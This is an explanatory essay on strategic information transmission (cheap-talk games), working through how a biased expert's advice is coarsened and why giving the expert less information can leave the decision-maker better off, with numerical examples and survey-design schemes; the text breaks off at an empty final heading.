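# When a less-informed expert adviser makes a decision-maker better off

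## What happens when a biased expert gives advice?

Strategic information transmission is the part of game theory that deals with advice from someone who has a stake in how the listener uses it. An expert knows a fact that bears on a decision, but the decision-maker does not. If both wanted the same thing, the expert would pass the fact on. Often they want slightly different things, as in lobbying, management consulting and financial advice, the examples given in *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007). The expert then has a reason to shade the advice, and the decision-maker, knowing this, has a reason to discount it.

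The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Thomas Schelling had pointed out in 1960 that costless talk works very differently between parties with common aims and parties with opposed ones. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, traces the 1982 model to curiosity about the cases in between. Later work on the model has found, among other odd results, that a decision-maker can be better off with an expert who knows less.

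### The model

In lecture slides from Duke University (2025), the expert is a company's manager and the decision-maker is its shareholders. The shareholders want the company's investment to match its prospects, which the manager can see but they cannot. The manager likes running a large company and wants to invest somewhat more.

The right amount of investment is a number from 0 to 1, called the state, which the shareholders don't know. Before any advice, they think every value is equally likely (a "uniform" distribution). After hearing the manager, they choose an action, the amount to invest. Their loss is the square of the distance between the action and the state, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The manager's loss is the square of the distance between the action and a target that exceeds the state by b. This fixed gap b is the manager's bias, and both parties know it. If b =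 0.1 and the state is 0.42, the shareholders want to invest 0.42 and the manager wants them to invest 0.52.

The manager can communicate only through cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, that nobody can check, and that bind nobody. The manager has no audited figures to show and cannot commit in advance to a reporting policy, and the shareholders cannot commit in advance to how they will respond. Wolitzky notes that lifting any one of these restrictions leads to a different theory (of verifiable disclosure, persuasion, or delegation).

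To predict what happens, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither party gains by changing only its own. In a game of advice, an equilibrium must meet three conditions. In every state, the expert sends a message that leads to the action it likes best among those its messages can bring about. After every message, the decision-maker takes the best action given its beliefs. With squared losses, this is the average of the states it still thinks possible. Those beliefs follow, by Bayes' rule, from the expert's actual strategy. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, describes equilibrium as a set of expectations that confirm themselves, and warns that it is a strong assumption about people who have had no chance to learn it from similar situations.

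### Why exact honesty does not last

Suppose the shareholders take the manager's reports at face value. In state 0.42 the manager reports 0.52 and gets the investment it wants. If the shareholders know the bias and subtract 0.1 from every report, the manager adds 0.2. If they subtract 0.2, it adds 0.3. No discount solves this, because whatever rule the shareholders use to turn a report into an exact estimate, the manager can send the report that belongs to a state 0.1 higher, except near the top of the scale, where it runs out of higher states to claim. Agreeing on a code such as "the state plus 0.1" fails for the same reason. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) restates the 1982 result that, with uniform states and squared losses, an expert can fully reveal the state in equilibrium only if the bias b is zero.

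A biased expert can gain from small lies. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. If the decision-maker trusted every report, an expert in state 0 who told the truth would get action 0, which is 3/16 below its ideal. Claiming 1/4 would get it an action only 1/16 too high, so it lies. With the same four states and a bias below 1/8, the smallest available lie would overshoot the expert's ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, so the expert would tell the truth. On a continuous scale, some lie is always small enough to benefit the expert, however slight the bias.

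### Why intervals survive

An expert who can say only "low" or "high" can't tell a small lie. The expert must choose between the truth and a big lie, and may well prefer the truth. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium works this way, with the expert dividing the range of possible states into intervals and revealing only which one contains the true state.

Between any two actions that its messages can bring about in an equilibrium, the expert prefers the one closer to its ideal action, which rises with the state. So there is one state at which it is indifferent between the two actions; below that state it prefers the lower action, and above it the higher one. The states that lead to each action therefore form a single unbroken range.

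The blocks also cannot be too fine. In the state where the expert is indifferent between two neighbouring actions, the expert's ideal is their midpoint, so the state is b below the midpoint. The decision-maker takes the lower action only for states up to that one, and the action is an average of those states, so it cannot be above that state. The lower action is therefore at least b below the midpoint, and the two actions are at least 2b apart. With b = 0.1, any two actions differ by at least 0.2, so only a handful fit between 0 and 1. Crawford and Sobel's theorem covers a much wider class of preferences than squared losses. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof, gave a counter-example to them and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

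The choice of words does not matter in the model, as long as each interval has its own. The manager could say "poor" or "good", or quote a precise figure. Blume and colleagues describe a version of the equilibrium in which the expert draws its report at random from the interval that contains the state, so a report of "0.47" sounds exact but reveals only the interval. Crawford explains that in equilibrium, a cheap-talk message means that the expert prefers the response it expects to that message over any other response it could get.

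### The example solved

Suppose the manager uses two messages, "low" for states below some cutoff c and "high" for states above it. Shareholders who hear "low" choose the middle of the lower interval, c/2. Those who hear "high" choose (1 + c)/2. A manager who sits exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so its ideal action, c + 0.1, must lie halfway between the two:

c + 0.1 = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

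This gives c = 0.3, with actions 0.15 and 0.65. At the cutoff, the manager would like 0.4, which is 0.25 from both actions. In state 0.2, it would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully says "low". In state 0.35, it would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "high".

The division has to be unequal. If the parties split the scale at 0.5, the actions would be 0.25 and 0.75. A manager in state 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and so would claim "high". An upward-biased expert will report a low state truthfully only if the lower message is precise enough, and the upper message vague enough, to make exaggerating unattractive.

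The same reasoning gives the lengths of the intervals in general. The decision-maker's action for each interval is the interval's midpoint, so the point halfway between the actions for two neighbouring intervals lies above their shared boundary by a quarter of the difference in their lengths. For the expert to be indifferent at the boundary, this distance must equal b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. With b = 0.1, the step is 0.4. Three intervals would have lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to 3L + 1.2. The total must be 1, which is impossible for any positive L, so the manager can convey at most two intervals.

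Expected loss, the average squared distance between the action and the decision-maker's ideal, measures how good the advice is. If the state is uniform on an interval of length L and the decision-maker picks the middle, the average squared error is L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L, so the interval adds L³/12 to the total. For lengths 0.3 and 0.7 this gives (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.0308, which Blume and colleagues also report. With no advice, the shareholders would choose 0.5 and expect a loss of 1/12, about 0.0833. If the manager were fully honest, they would lose nothing. A biased manager using two messages therefore removes a little over 60 per cent of the loss they would expect without advice. More than nine-tenths of the remaining loss comes from the upper interval.

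For any bias, write N for the number of intervals. The lengths start at some L, grow by 4b each time and sum to 1, which gives a first interval of 1/N − 2b(N − 1). That length is positive only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

and this is the limit on how many intervals an equilibrium can have. Adding up the cubes of the lengths gives the expected loss:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss from N equal intervals. The second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal, and it grows with the bias. For N = 2 and b = 0.1, the two terms are 0.0208 and 0.01. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models and works out the partitions for biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The table adds three more biases and the losses calculated from the formula.

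| Bias b | Most intervals | Cutoffs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.0263 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.0308 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

A bias of a hundredth of the scale already removes most of the expert's ability to be precise. The number of intervals is at best a rough guide to the decision-maker's loss. At b = 0.08 the lowest of the three intervals covers just over one per cent of the scale, and with two intervals the loss would be 0.0272, hardly worse. When there are two intervals, the lower one shrinks as the bias grows and disappears when b reaches 1/4. From there on the expert conveys nothing, even though it still knows the state exactly and its ideal decision still moves one for one with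 the decision-maker's.

### Babbling

At every level of bias, even zero, there is an equilibrium in which the expert conveys nothing, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. The manager loses nothing by talking at random if the shareholders ignore the advice, and the shareholders are right to ignore advice that is random. The example has both a babbling equilibrium and the equilibrium with the cutoff at 0.3, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one will occur.

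Most applications assume the equilibrium with the most intervals, as Crawford and Sobel suggested, because both parties prefer it to every other equilibrium before the expert learns the state. Wolitzky sets out a more formal argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel. An expert biased upwards should be able to reveal the lowest state credibly, since nobody would suspect it of understating. In a reasonable equilibrium, then, an expert in that state should not want to reveal it. In the example, the expert in state 0 would like an action of 0.1. Under babbling it gets 0.5, so it would much rather reveal the state and get 0. With the cutoff at 0.3 it gets 0.15, which is closer to its ideal than 0 is, so it keeps to its message. In the uniform case, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes this test. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) show that play converges to an informative equilibrium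 if messages must rise with the state and the parties keep adjusting to each other's last strategy. I think these arguments are persuasive for parties who share a language and deal with each other repeatedly, but weaker for strangers meeting for the first time.

### The expert loses too

Before the expert learns the state, it expects to lose from the vagueness of its advice, just as the decision-maker does. The decision-maker allows for the bias, so its actions are right on average. In the example it chooses 0.15 with probability 0.3 and 0.65 with probability 0.7, which averages 0.5, the same as the average state. The expert therefore can't push the average action up, and its expected loss is the decision-maker's plus b², where b is the gap between their ideal actions. That loss is 0.0408 with two intervals, 0.0933 with babbling and 0.01 with full honesty, so an expert who could commit in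 advance to telling the truth would do so.

Once the manager knows the state, its view can change. In state 0.4, for example, it wants exactly 0.5, which babbling would have given it, but with the cutoff at 0.3 it gets 0.65. A manager whom the shareholders trusted completely would exaggerate every time. Both parties are worse off because the expert decides what to say after it knows the state and is not bound by any earlier promise.

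### More information and the lone decision-maker

More information never hurts someone who observes a signal and then acts on it alone. David Blackwell made this precise in the early 1950s. An information structure is the rule that determines which signal a person sees in each state. One structure is a garbling of another if someone could produce it by adding randomness to the other's signal, without looking at the state again. Blackwell proved that one structure is at least as good as a second in every decision problem, whatever the payoffs, exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

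Half of the theorem is almost obvious. A person with the better signal could always garble it herself and act as if she had the worse one, so having it cannot leave her worse off. Coarsening, which replaces exact knowledge with knowledge of a category, is the simplest kind of garbling. Shareholders who could see for themselves which third of the scale contained the state would expect a loss of 1/108, or about 0.009. If they could see which sixth contained it, they would expect a loss of about 0.002. The theorem does not rank every pair of signals. If one signal splits the scale at 0.3 and another splits it at 0.5, neither is a garbling of the other, and which is better depends on the decision.

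A decision-maker who sees a signal directly can ignore any part of it that doesn't help, so extra detail does no harm. When a biased expert sees the signal and reports on it, the expert would have to do the ignoring, and has reasons not to. For example, a manager who knows that the state is 0.45 cannot credibly report as though they knew only which half of the scale it was in, because they would rather say "high". Since what experts know affects what they have reason to say, a decision-maker may gain from an expert whose knowledge is coarser.

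## How can an expert who knows less tell a decision-maker more?

Suppose the shareholders can pay for either a rough survey of the company's prospects, which places the right amount of investment in one of a few bands, or a detailed one, which gives the exact figure. Only the manager sees the result. The rough survey can leave the shareholders better informed, because a manager who knows only the band has less to gain from exaggerating.

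In *Informational control and organizational design*, Ivanov (2010) calls this kind of restriction informational control, meaning that the decision-maker limits how precise the expert's information is without seeing its content. The shareholders would have no reason to limit the survey's precision if they could read it themselves.

### When an honest estimate is safe

A manager who has seen only a rough survey has a best estimate of the state, which is the average of the states the survey leaves possible. Its expected loss from any action is the squared distance between the action and the sum of the estimate and b, plus the variance of the state around the estimate. The variance doesn't depend on what the shareholders do, so it doesn't affect what the manager wants to say. A manager whose estimate is 0.1 therefore behaves like one who is certain that the state is 0.1.

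Suppose now that the survey can lead to only a few different estimates, and that the shareholders believe whichever one the manager reports. They take that estimate as their action, which is the best they can do if the report is honest. Let m be the manager's true estimate and n the next one up. The manager's ideal action is m + b. If it reports m, the action falls short of the ideal by b. If it reports n, the action overshoots the ideal by n − m − b. Honesty is at least as good as the lie when

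n − m − b ≥ b, or n − m ≥ 2b

Claiming an even higher estimate would overshoot by more, and claiming a lower one would fall further short than telling the truth would. So if neighbouring estimates are always at least 2b apart, the manager reports honestly, and the shareholders are right to believe the report. If two estimates are less than 2b apart, a manager with the lower one prefers to claim the higher, so the manager does not always report honestly.

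The condition depends only on how far apart the estimates are, so it does not matter how the manager arrived at them. A survey that sorts states into bands can satisfy it, and so can one that makes random errors, but a biased manager who knows the exact state cannot.

### Five bands

With b = 0.1, the estimates must be at least 0.2 apart. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands and let the manager learn only which band contains the state. Its possible estimates are then the middles of the bands: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They are exactly 0.2 apart, so honesty just holds. A manager in the lowest band would like an action of 0.2. The truth gets it 0.1 and claiming the next band gets it 0.3, and it is indifferent between the two. (With four bands the manager would strictly prefer the truth.)

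The shareholders then learn which fifth of the scale contains the state. Their expected loss is the square of the band's width divided by 12, which is 0.04/12, or about 0.0033. With a manager who knows the state exactly, the loss is 0.0308, more than nine times as much. In the earlier table, the loss is also 0.0033 with a fully informed manager whose bias is 0.01, so the rough survey reduces the shareholders' loss about as much as cutting the manager's bias to a tenth of its size.

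The manager tells the truth because it doesn't know the exact state. In state 0.19, which is in the lowest band, the manager's ideal action is 0.29. The truth leads to action 0.1 and a loss of 0.0361, while claiming the next band leads to action 0.3 and a loss of only 0.0001, so a manager who knew the state would lie. In state 0.01, also in the lowest band, the two losses are reversed. A manager who knows only that the state is between 0 and 0.2 has to consider the average loss over that whole range. That average is 0.0133 for both the truth and the lie, so it has no reason to lie.

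If the manager could see the exact state while the shareholders still trusted its reports about bands, it would claim the next band up whenever the state lay in the upper half of any band but the top one, which is 40 per cent of the time. The shareholders would eventually notice that "second band" now meant anything from 0.1 to 0.3 and would lower their response to it, which would change the manager's incentives again. These adjustments could settle only at an equilibrium of the original game, which has at most two messages. The five-band arrangement therefore works only if the manager knows no more than the band and the shareholders are confident of that.

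In the standard model, each interval has to be 4b longer than the one before it, to deter a manager whose state is just below a border from reporting the next interval up. A manager who knows only which band the state is in cannot tell when it is near a border and always reasons as if it were in the middle, so equal bands of width 2b are enough to prevent misreporting.

The smaller the bias b, the larger the proportional gain from the rough survey. Equal bands of width 2b give a loss of b²/3. In the standard model, the most informative equilibrium has roughly 1/√(2b) intervals when b is small, which gives a loss of about b/3. The rough survey therefore multiplies the loss by about b. With a bias of 0.01, a manager with the rough survey can report honestly on 50 bands, compared with seven intervals for a fully informed manager, and the loss is about a hundred times smaller.

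The manager gains as well, because its expected loss always equals the shareholders' plus b², however detailed the survey is. This loss is 0.0133 with five bands, compared with 0.0408 if the manager knows the state exactly. If the manager had to choose a survey in advance, it would pick the rough one. It would want the detailed one only if it could look at it without the shareholders knowing.

### Too little knowledge and too much

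Coarse knowledge also has a drawback, since the manager can't pass on what they never learned. The table shows how the shareholders' loss varies with the number of equal bands the manager can tell apart, with the bias fixed at 0.1. Each row assumes the most informative equilibrium.

| Bands the manager can tell apart | What it reports | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0.0833 |
| 2 | the band | 0.0208 |
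| 3 | the band | 0.0093 |
| 4 | the band | 0.0052 |
| 5 | the band | 0.0033 |
| 6 | one of three groups of bands | 0.0139 |
| Exact state | below or above 0.3 | 0.0308 |

With up to five bands, the shareholders learn everything the manager knows. With six, the estimates for neighbouring bands are only 0.167 apart, and a manager who knows the state is in the lowest band would rather report the second. The most informative equilibrium then has one message for the lowest band, another for the next two and another for the top three, and the loss is four times as high as with five bands. Even a manager who knows only which half of the scale contains the state is more useful to the shareholders than one who knows the state exactly.

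Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, established the general pattern for an adviser and a listener with misaligned incentives. Better information for the adviser improves the advice up to a point, but the advice is best when the adviser's information is still imperfect. Fischer and Stocken suggested that the model fits equity research analysts, who tell investors what a company is worth. If it does, giving analysts better access to the company could leave investors with a poorer idea of its value, even if the analysts' own idea improves.

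The suspicion that better information might not help is as old as the theory of cheap talk. Frug (2014), in *Strategic Learning And Information Transmission*, credits the start of the literature jointly to Crawford and Sobel and to Green and Stokey's 1980 working paper, *A Two-Person Game of Information Transmission*, which was not published in a journal until 2007. Green and Stokey considered an organisation in which one member gathers information and passes it on, and another decides. The two may disagree about how good an outcome is and about how likely each state was to begin with. Green and Stokey (2007) conclude that, in general, better information may not improve the members' welfare, and they give conditions under which it does. Their setting is much broader than an evenly spread state and squared losses, so the five-band result does not just result from those assumptions. Green also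 studied a version in which the decision-maker plans the decision rule in advance, and there too better information for the expert can do harm.

### The art dealer

The same effect can appear without a scale or a fixed bias. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions*, give the example of a dealer who offers a piece of art to a collector. The piece is equally likely to be an original, a good fake that is almost indistinguishable from an original, or a poor fake that an art expert would recognise. The collector wants only originals. The dealer is happy to sell an original or a good fake, but not a poor fake, because the buyer would probably find out eventually and the dealer's reputation would suffer. Both get 0 if there is no sale, and otherwise their payoffs are as follows.

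| Piece | Dealer | Collector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Good fake | 1 | −5 |
| Poor fake | −5 | −5 |

Suppose first that the dealer can tell all three apart. If some claim could persuade the collector to buy, the dealer would make it about good fakes as well as originals. The collector would then get an original half the time and a good fake the other half, and would lose 2 on average. So the collector never buys, and both get 0.

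Now suppose the dealer is not an art expert and can't tell a good fake from a poor one, but still knows from the source whether a piece is original. Selling a fake then brings the dealer 1 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −2, so the dealer no longer wants to sell fakes. The collector can therefore believe the dealer when told that a piece is original. Originals come up a third of the time, so each side's expected payoff is 1/3.

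This dealer is honest about good fakes only because any fake might be a poor one, and the loss from selling a poor fake has to be large enough to deter the dealer. If that loss were only 0.5, the dealer would gain 0.25 on average from selling a fake of unknown quality, and would pass fakes off as originals. The collector would then go back to buying nothing. The penalty plays the same role here as the distance between neighbouring bands does for the manager.

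Arieli and colleagues also prove that, when the decision-maker has only two possible actions, such as buying or not buying, any limit on the expert's knowledge that strictly benefits the expert leaves the decision-maker at least as well off. With two actions, the best equilibrium takes one of two forms. Either the expert recommends its preferred action and the decision-maker follows, or the decision-maker ignores the expert and acts on prior beliefs. If the decision-maker would follow a fully informed expert, that expert already gets its favourite action in every state, so limiting its knowledge can't make it better off. A limit can therefore help the expert only if the decision-maker would ignore a fully informed expert but follows the less-informed one. The decision-maker follows only when doing so is at least as good as ignoring the advice, so the limit can't make the decision-maker worse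 off.

The reverse does not hold, because the collector can gain from the dealer's ignorance at the dealer's expense. If the collector's payoff from a good fake is −0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, a fully informed dealer sells both originals and good fakes. The collector still buys because the average gain per purchase is 0.25. The dealer expects 2/3 and the collector 1/6. A dealer who can't tell the fakes apart sells only originals, and each side expects 1/3, so the dealer would resist being less informed. This conflict cannot arise in the manager's case, since the two expected losses always differ by exactly b².

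### When ignorance does not help

An unbiased expert reports everything it knows, so limiting its knowledge only hurts the decision-maker. A limit also hurts when the expert's bias is small compared with the coarseness of the limit. Five bands are about as good as full information when the bias is 0.01, and worse when it is smaller. The shareholders therefore need a fair idea of the bias before they choose a survey. If they underestimate it and choose five bands for a manager whose bias is 0.15, the estimates are too close together, and the manager can convey only whether the state is in the lowest two bands or the top three. The loss is then 0.0233, much higher than the 0.0033 they would face if the manager could convey all five bands, but lower than the 0.0433 they would face if they had set no limit.

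No fixed survey helps when the bias b is above 1/4. In any equilibrium, two neighbouring actions have to be at least 2b apart, however little the expert knows. Suppose the message that leads to the lowest action covers a share p of the states. The average of those states is at least p/2, which is what it would be if they were all at the bottom of the scale. The average of the remaining states is at most (1 + p)/2, so the two averages differ by at most 1/2. The second-lowest action can't be above the average of the remaining states, so it is at most 1/2 above the lowest. Two actions are therefore possible only if 2b is at most 1/2, which means b is at most 1/4. Adding random errors to the survey doesn't remove this limit, because the argument holds however the survey sorts the states.

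A fully informed expert's advice is almost worthless when the expert's bias is just below 1/4, and at 1/4 the expert conveys nothing. An expert who knows only which half of the scale contains the state still reports that half honestly at a bias of exactly 1/4, and the decision-maker's loss stays at 0.0208.

Limiting what an expert knows sometimes cannot help, even when the bias is moderate. Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gives an example with three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1, and a bias of 1/3. A fully informed expert reveals whether the state is 0 but groups the other two, which leaves the decision-maker with an expected loss of 1/24. Limiting the expert's knowledge cannot reduce this loss, because any two actions must be at least 2/3 apart. Only two actions therefore fit between 0 and 1, and the fully informed expert already divides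 the states between two messages in the best possible way. Coarse knowledge helps most when the state can take many values, because a fully informed expert can then tell many small lies.

It also matters that the expert's preferences depend on the state. *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver* (Whitmeyer, 2023) proves that when they don't, as with a salesperson who earns the same commission whatever the customer needs, a better-informed expert leaves the decision-maker at least as well off in both the best and the worst equilibrium. The reason is simplest for the best equilibrium. Such an expert must be indifferent between all the messages it sends, since otherwise it would always send its favourite. If it learned more, it could ignore the extra detail and send the same messages as before, with no reason to do otherwise. By contrast, learning that the state is 0.19 changes which report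 the manager prefers.

The shareholders in the example hear only from the manager, and other sources of information can change the result in either direction. Arieli and colleagues point out that with three or more experts who all know the state, there is an equilibrium in which every expert tells the truth and the decision-maker follows the majority. No single expert can change the outcome by lying, so nobody has to restrict what the experts know. But this honesty is fragile, because experts with a shared bias would all do better if they agreed on the same lie. A decision-maker with private information of her own may also do worse than one without it. In Moreno de Barreda's example with three states, the decision-maker gets a signal that matches the true state 70 per cent of the time. An expert in state 0 knows that if they exaggerate, the signal will probably pull her action back down.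 This makes exaggerating less risky, so the expert no longer tells the truth about state 0. All communication stops, and the decision-maker's expected loss rises from about 0.042 without the signal to about 0.071 with it.

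## What is the best information to let a biased expert see?

The five-band survey is only one of many that the shareholders could commission. They could make the bands unequal, add random errors, run several surveys in turn, or hide from the manager how the survey works. By choosing the survey, the decision-maker designs the expert's information structure.

The shareholders need to consider only surveys whose results the manager would report honestly. If the manager would send the same message after two different results, a survey that merges those results into one leads to the same actions. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, prove a version of this for problems with finitely many states.

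When reports are honest, the loss has a simple form. The variance of the state is 1/12 before any survey. Part of it becomes variation between the manager's possible estimates, and the rest remains as uncertainty around each estimate, which is the shareholders' loss:

expected loss = 1/12 − variance of the estimates

So the shareholders want the estimates as spread out as possible, with neighbouring ones at least 2b apart to keep the manager honest.

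### Choosing the bands

Ivanov worked out the best division of the scale into unbroken bands when the state is uniformly distributed. The middles of two neighbouring bands must be at least 2b apart. That distance is half the bands' combined length, so any two neighbours must together cover at least 4b. Equal bands meet this condition if there are at most 1/(2b) of them. When 1/(2b) is a whole number, the best division is that many equal bands, such as five when b = 0.1.

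For other biases, unequal bands can be better. At b = 0.2, at most two equal bands work, and the loss is 0.0208. Three bands of lengths 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 also work, because their middles are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, exactly 2b apart, and they reduce the loss to 0.0193. A third band doesn't always help. At b = 0.24, the three lengths would have to be 0.04, 0.92 and 0.04, with a loss of 0.0649, so the shareholders would do better with two halves.

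Unequal bands take up less room than equal ones only when the number of bands is odd and each narrow band sits next to a wide one. An even number of bands divides into neighbouring pairs that each need a length of at least 4b, so making the bands unequal saves no room.

### Letting signals overlap

Unbroken bands are not always the best design. At b = 0.126, neighbouring estimates must be at least 0.252 apart, so any two neighbouring bands must have a combined length of at least 0.504. Four bands would therefore need a total length of at least 1.008, but the scale is only 1 long. The shareholders' best design with unbroken bands is three equal ones, with a loss of 0.0093.

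Four estimates do fit if the two middle signals overlap. If the borders between the four bands are at 0.244, 0.5 and 0.756, the gaps between neighbouring estimates are 0.25 at the two ends, which is slightly too small, and 0.256 in the middle, which is slightly larger than necessary. The signals overlap if, when the state is in one of the two middle bands, the survey mistakenly reports the other middle band one time in 128. Each middle signal is then slightly less informative about the state, so the two middle estimates move towards each other and away from the outer two.

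| Signal | Probability | Estimate without mistakes | Estimate with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.244 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Lower middle | 0.256 | 0.372 | 0.374 |
| Upper middle | 0.256 | 0.628 | 0.626 |
| Highest | 0.244 | 0.878 | 0.878 |

All three gaps are now exactly 0.252, and the manager reports honestly. The loss is 0.0055, about 40 per cent lower than with three bands. The mistakes slightly reduce the precision of the shareholders' information in the middle of the scale, but without them there would be no fourth signal.

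The mistakes don't have to be random. A survey that always labelled states between 0.371 and 0.373 "upper middle" and states between 0.627 and 0.629 "lower middle" would give the same four estimates with the same probabilities, and so the same loss.

Lyu and Suen mention two 2022 papers, by Kreutzkamp and by Lou, showing that the best design can be built from ordinary bands and regions in which two signals overlap. In the example, overlap at either end of the scale would make the survey less informative than it could be. If the lowest two signals overlapped, the shareholders could replace them with two separate bands that had the same second estimate and a lower first one. The gap above the second estimate would stay the same, the gap below it would grow, and the survey would reveal more.

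The four-signal survey works only if the shareholders know the bias very precisely. If the bias is really 0.127, a manager who gets the lowest signal would rather report the next one. The manager can then convey at most whether the signal is the lowest, and the loss is 0.037, about the same as with a fully informed manager. The shareholders can leave a margin for error by designing the survey for a bias of 0.13, with end bands of 0.22. The manager then reports honestly at every smaller bias too, and the loss is 0.0069. For biases above about 0.134, a four-signal survey built this way is worse than three equal bands.

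### Surveys in two stages

For the manager to report a single survey honestly, its estimates must be a certain distance apart, which always leaves the shareholders with some loss. In *Dynamic Informational Control*, Ivanov (2011) constructs a two-stage procedure that eliminates this loss, provided the bias is not too large relative to the range of states.

In the example, the first survey can narrow the state down to two values exactly half a scale apart. If the state is 0.42, the manager learns that it is either 0.42 or 0.92. The manager reports this pair to the shareholders, who then commission a second survey that only distinguishes between those two values. The manager learns which one is correct and reports it, and the shareholders act on the report.

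At the second stage, the manager can choose only between actions that are 0.5 apart. In state 0.42 the manager's ideal action is 0.52, so the true report leads to an action 0.1 from the ideal and the false one to an action 0.4 away. At the first stage, if the manager lies by naming a pair that doesn't contain the state, the second survey reveals nothing, and the manager has to choose an action without knowing whether the state is 0.42 or 0.92. The best choice is then 0.77, which is 0.25 from the ideal in either case and gives a loss of 0.0625. Honesty gives a loss of 0.01, so the manager is better off giving up the chance to exaggerate in order to learn the state.

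Both stages work for any bias up to 1/4. Above that, the manager would rather guess the state and get the action it prefers on average than learn the state and get an action that is too low by b. If the scale has no ends, the two values in each pair can be as far apart as necessary. Ivanov finds that, under some conditions on the distribution of states, the expert can then be induced to reveal everything, whatever the bias.

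The second survey must depend on the manager's first report. If it showed only which half of the scale the state was in, a manager with the pair 0.42 and 0.92 could report the pair 0.02 and 0.52, learn from the second survey that the state was in the lower half, and then claim 0.52. The procedure also fails if the manager has another source of information. A manager who already knows which half the state is in learns the exact state from the first survey and doesn't need the second.

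### Falling cutoffs

Ivanov (2015), in *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, offers a simpler procedure in which the tests do not depend on the manager's reports. Each test shows the manager only whether the state is above a cutoff, and the cutoffs fall from one test to the next. The manager reports each result, and testing stops when he first reports "above". The shareholders then act on the narrow range between that cutoff and the previous one.

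With b = 0.1, the cutoffs could fall in steps of 0.01 from 0.99 to 0.4, with one last test at 0.2. A manager who learns that the state is above the current cutoff can no longer exaggerate, because the higher actions were tied to earlier tests, where they already reported "below". A manager who learns that the state is below the cutoff could still claim "above" and get an action close to the cutoff. But they know only that the state is somewhere between 0 and the cutoff, so that action would probably be too high even for them.

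This deterrent weakens as the cutoffs fall and disappears at a cutoff of 4b, so the steps of 0.01 stop at 0.4. The final test divides the remaining states into two bands, each 0.2 wide. The shareholders' loss is 0.0013, compared with 0.0033 for the five-band survey. With a bias of 0.01, the same method reduces the loss to about 1/25 of the loss under the best single survey. Ivanov proves that this advantage grows without limit as the bias shrinks.

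Ivanov suggests using the method in defence procurement. The right budget for a weapon might depend on the highest temperature at which it works, and the military tends to want more expensive weapons than the US Congress does. Congress could require the military to test the weapon at successively lower temperatures and report each result before the next test.

According to Ivanov, knowing beforehand whether the state is above or below some level does not change the manager's incentives, while such knowledge can destroy communication in the two-stage procedure. In the example, the manager's incentives do stay the same if it knows that the state is below some level, but not if it knows that the state is above one. A manager who knows that the state is above 0.7 and then learns that it is below 0.9 would like an action of about 0.9. It can get this by falsely reporting "above", which gives it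 an expected loss of 0.003, compared with 0.01 if it reports truthfully.

### A survey that only the decision-maker understands

All these methods fail when the bias is large. Krähmer (2021), in *Information Design and Strategic Communication*, shows that a decision-maker can still do almost as well as if she knew the state herself, by secretly choosing at random among information structures. Only she knows which one she chose, so she can check whether the expert's report is consistent with it.

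In the example, the shareholders could divide the scale into bands between 0.01 and 0.02 wide, drawing the exact width and the starting point at random and keeping both secret from the manager. The manager sees only the middle of the band that contains the state, say 0.4213, while the shareholders know all the middles. A manager who wants to exaggerate doesn't know the other middles, so any false figure will almost certainly be one the survey could not have produced. If the shareholders respond to such a figure by assuming the state is 0 and investing nothing, the manager does worse by lying than by telling the truth, however large its bias.

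The manager in this scheme may know the state very well, or even exactly, but doesn't know which reports the shareholders would find believable. The scheme fails if the manager learns the width and starting point of the bands, because it can then pick a higher figure from the list.

The scheme also relies on the shareholders punishing a manager who reports an impossible figure, which they may not want to do. In equilibrium the manager never reports one, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the shareholders should believe if they see one, and the theory allows them to assume the worst. But if managers sometimes misread the survey or mistype the result, impossible figures will occasionally come from honest managers, and the sensible response will be to invest roughly the amount reported. A manager who expects this response will add 0.1 to every figure.

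The shareholders could avoid the threat by using a code. They secretly draw a number r between 0 and 1, and the survey shows the manager the state plus r, starting again from 0 if the total goes past 1. The manager reports this figure, and they subtract r to recover the state. A manager who adds an amount d to the figure has an expected loss of b² + d(1 − d), which is lowest when d is 0. Adding 0.1 would usually give the manager exactly what it wants, but a tenth of the time it would push the decoded figure past the top of the scale and lead to an action near 0. The manager here is only a messenger and knows nothing about the state. If it learned that the state was below 0.9, it could safely add 0.1 every time.

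### When the expert chooses what to learn

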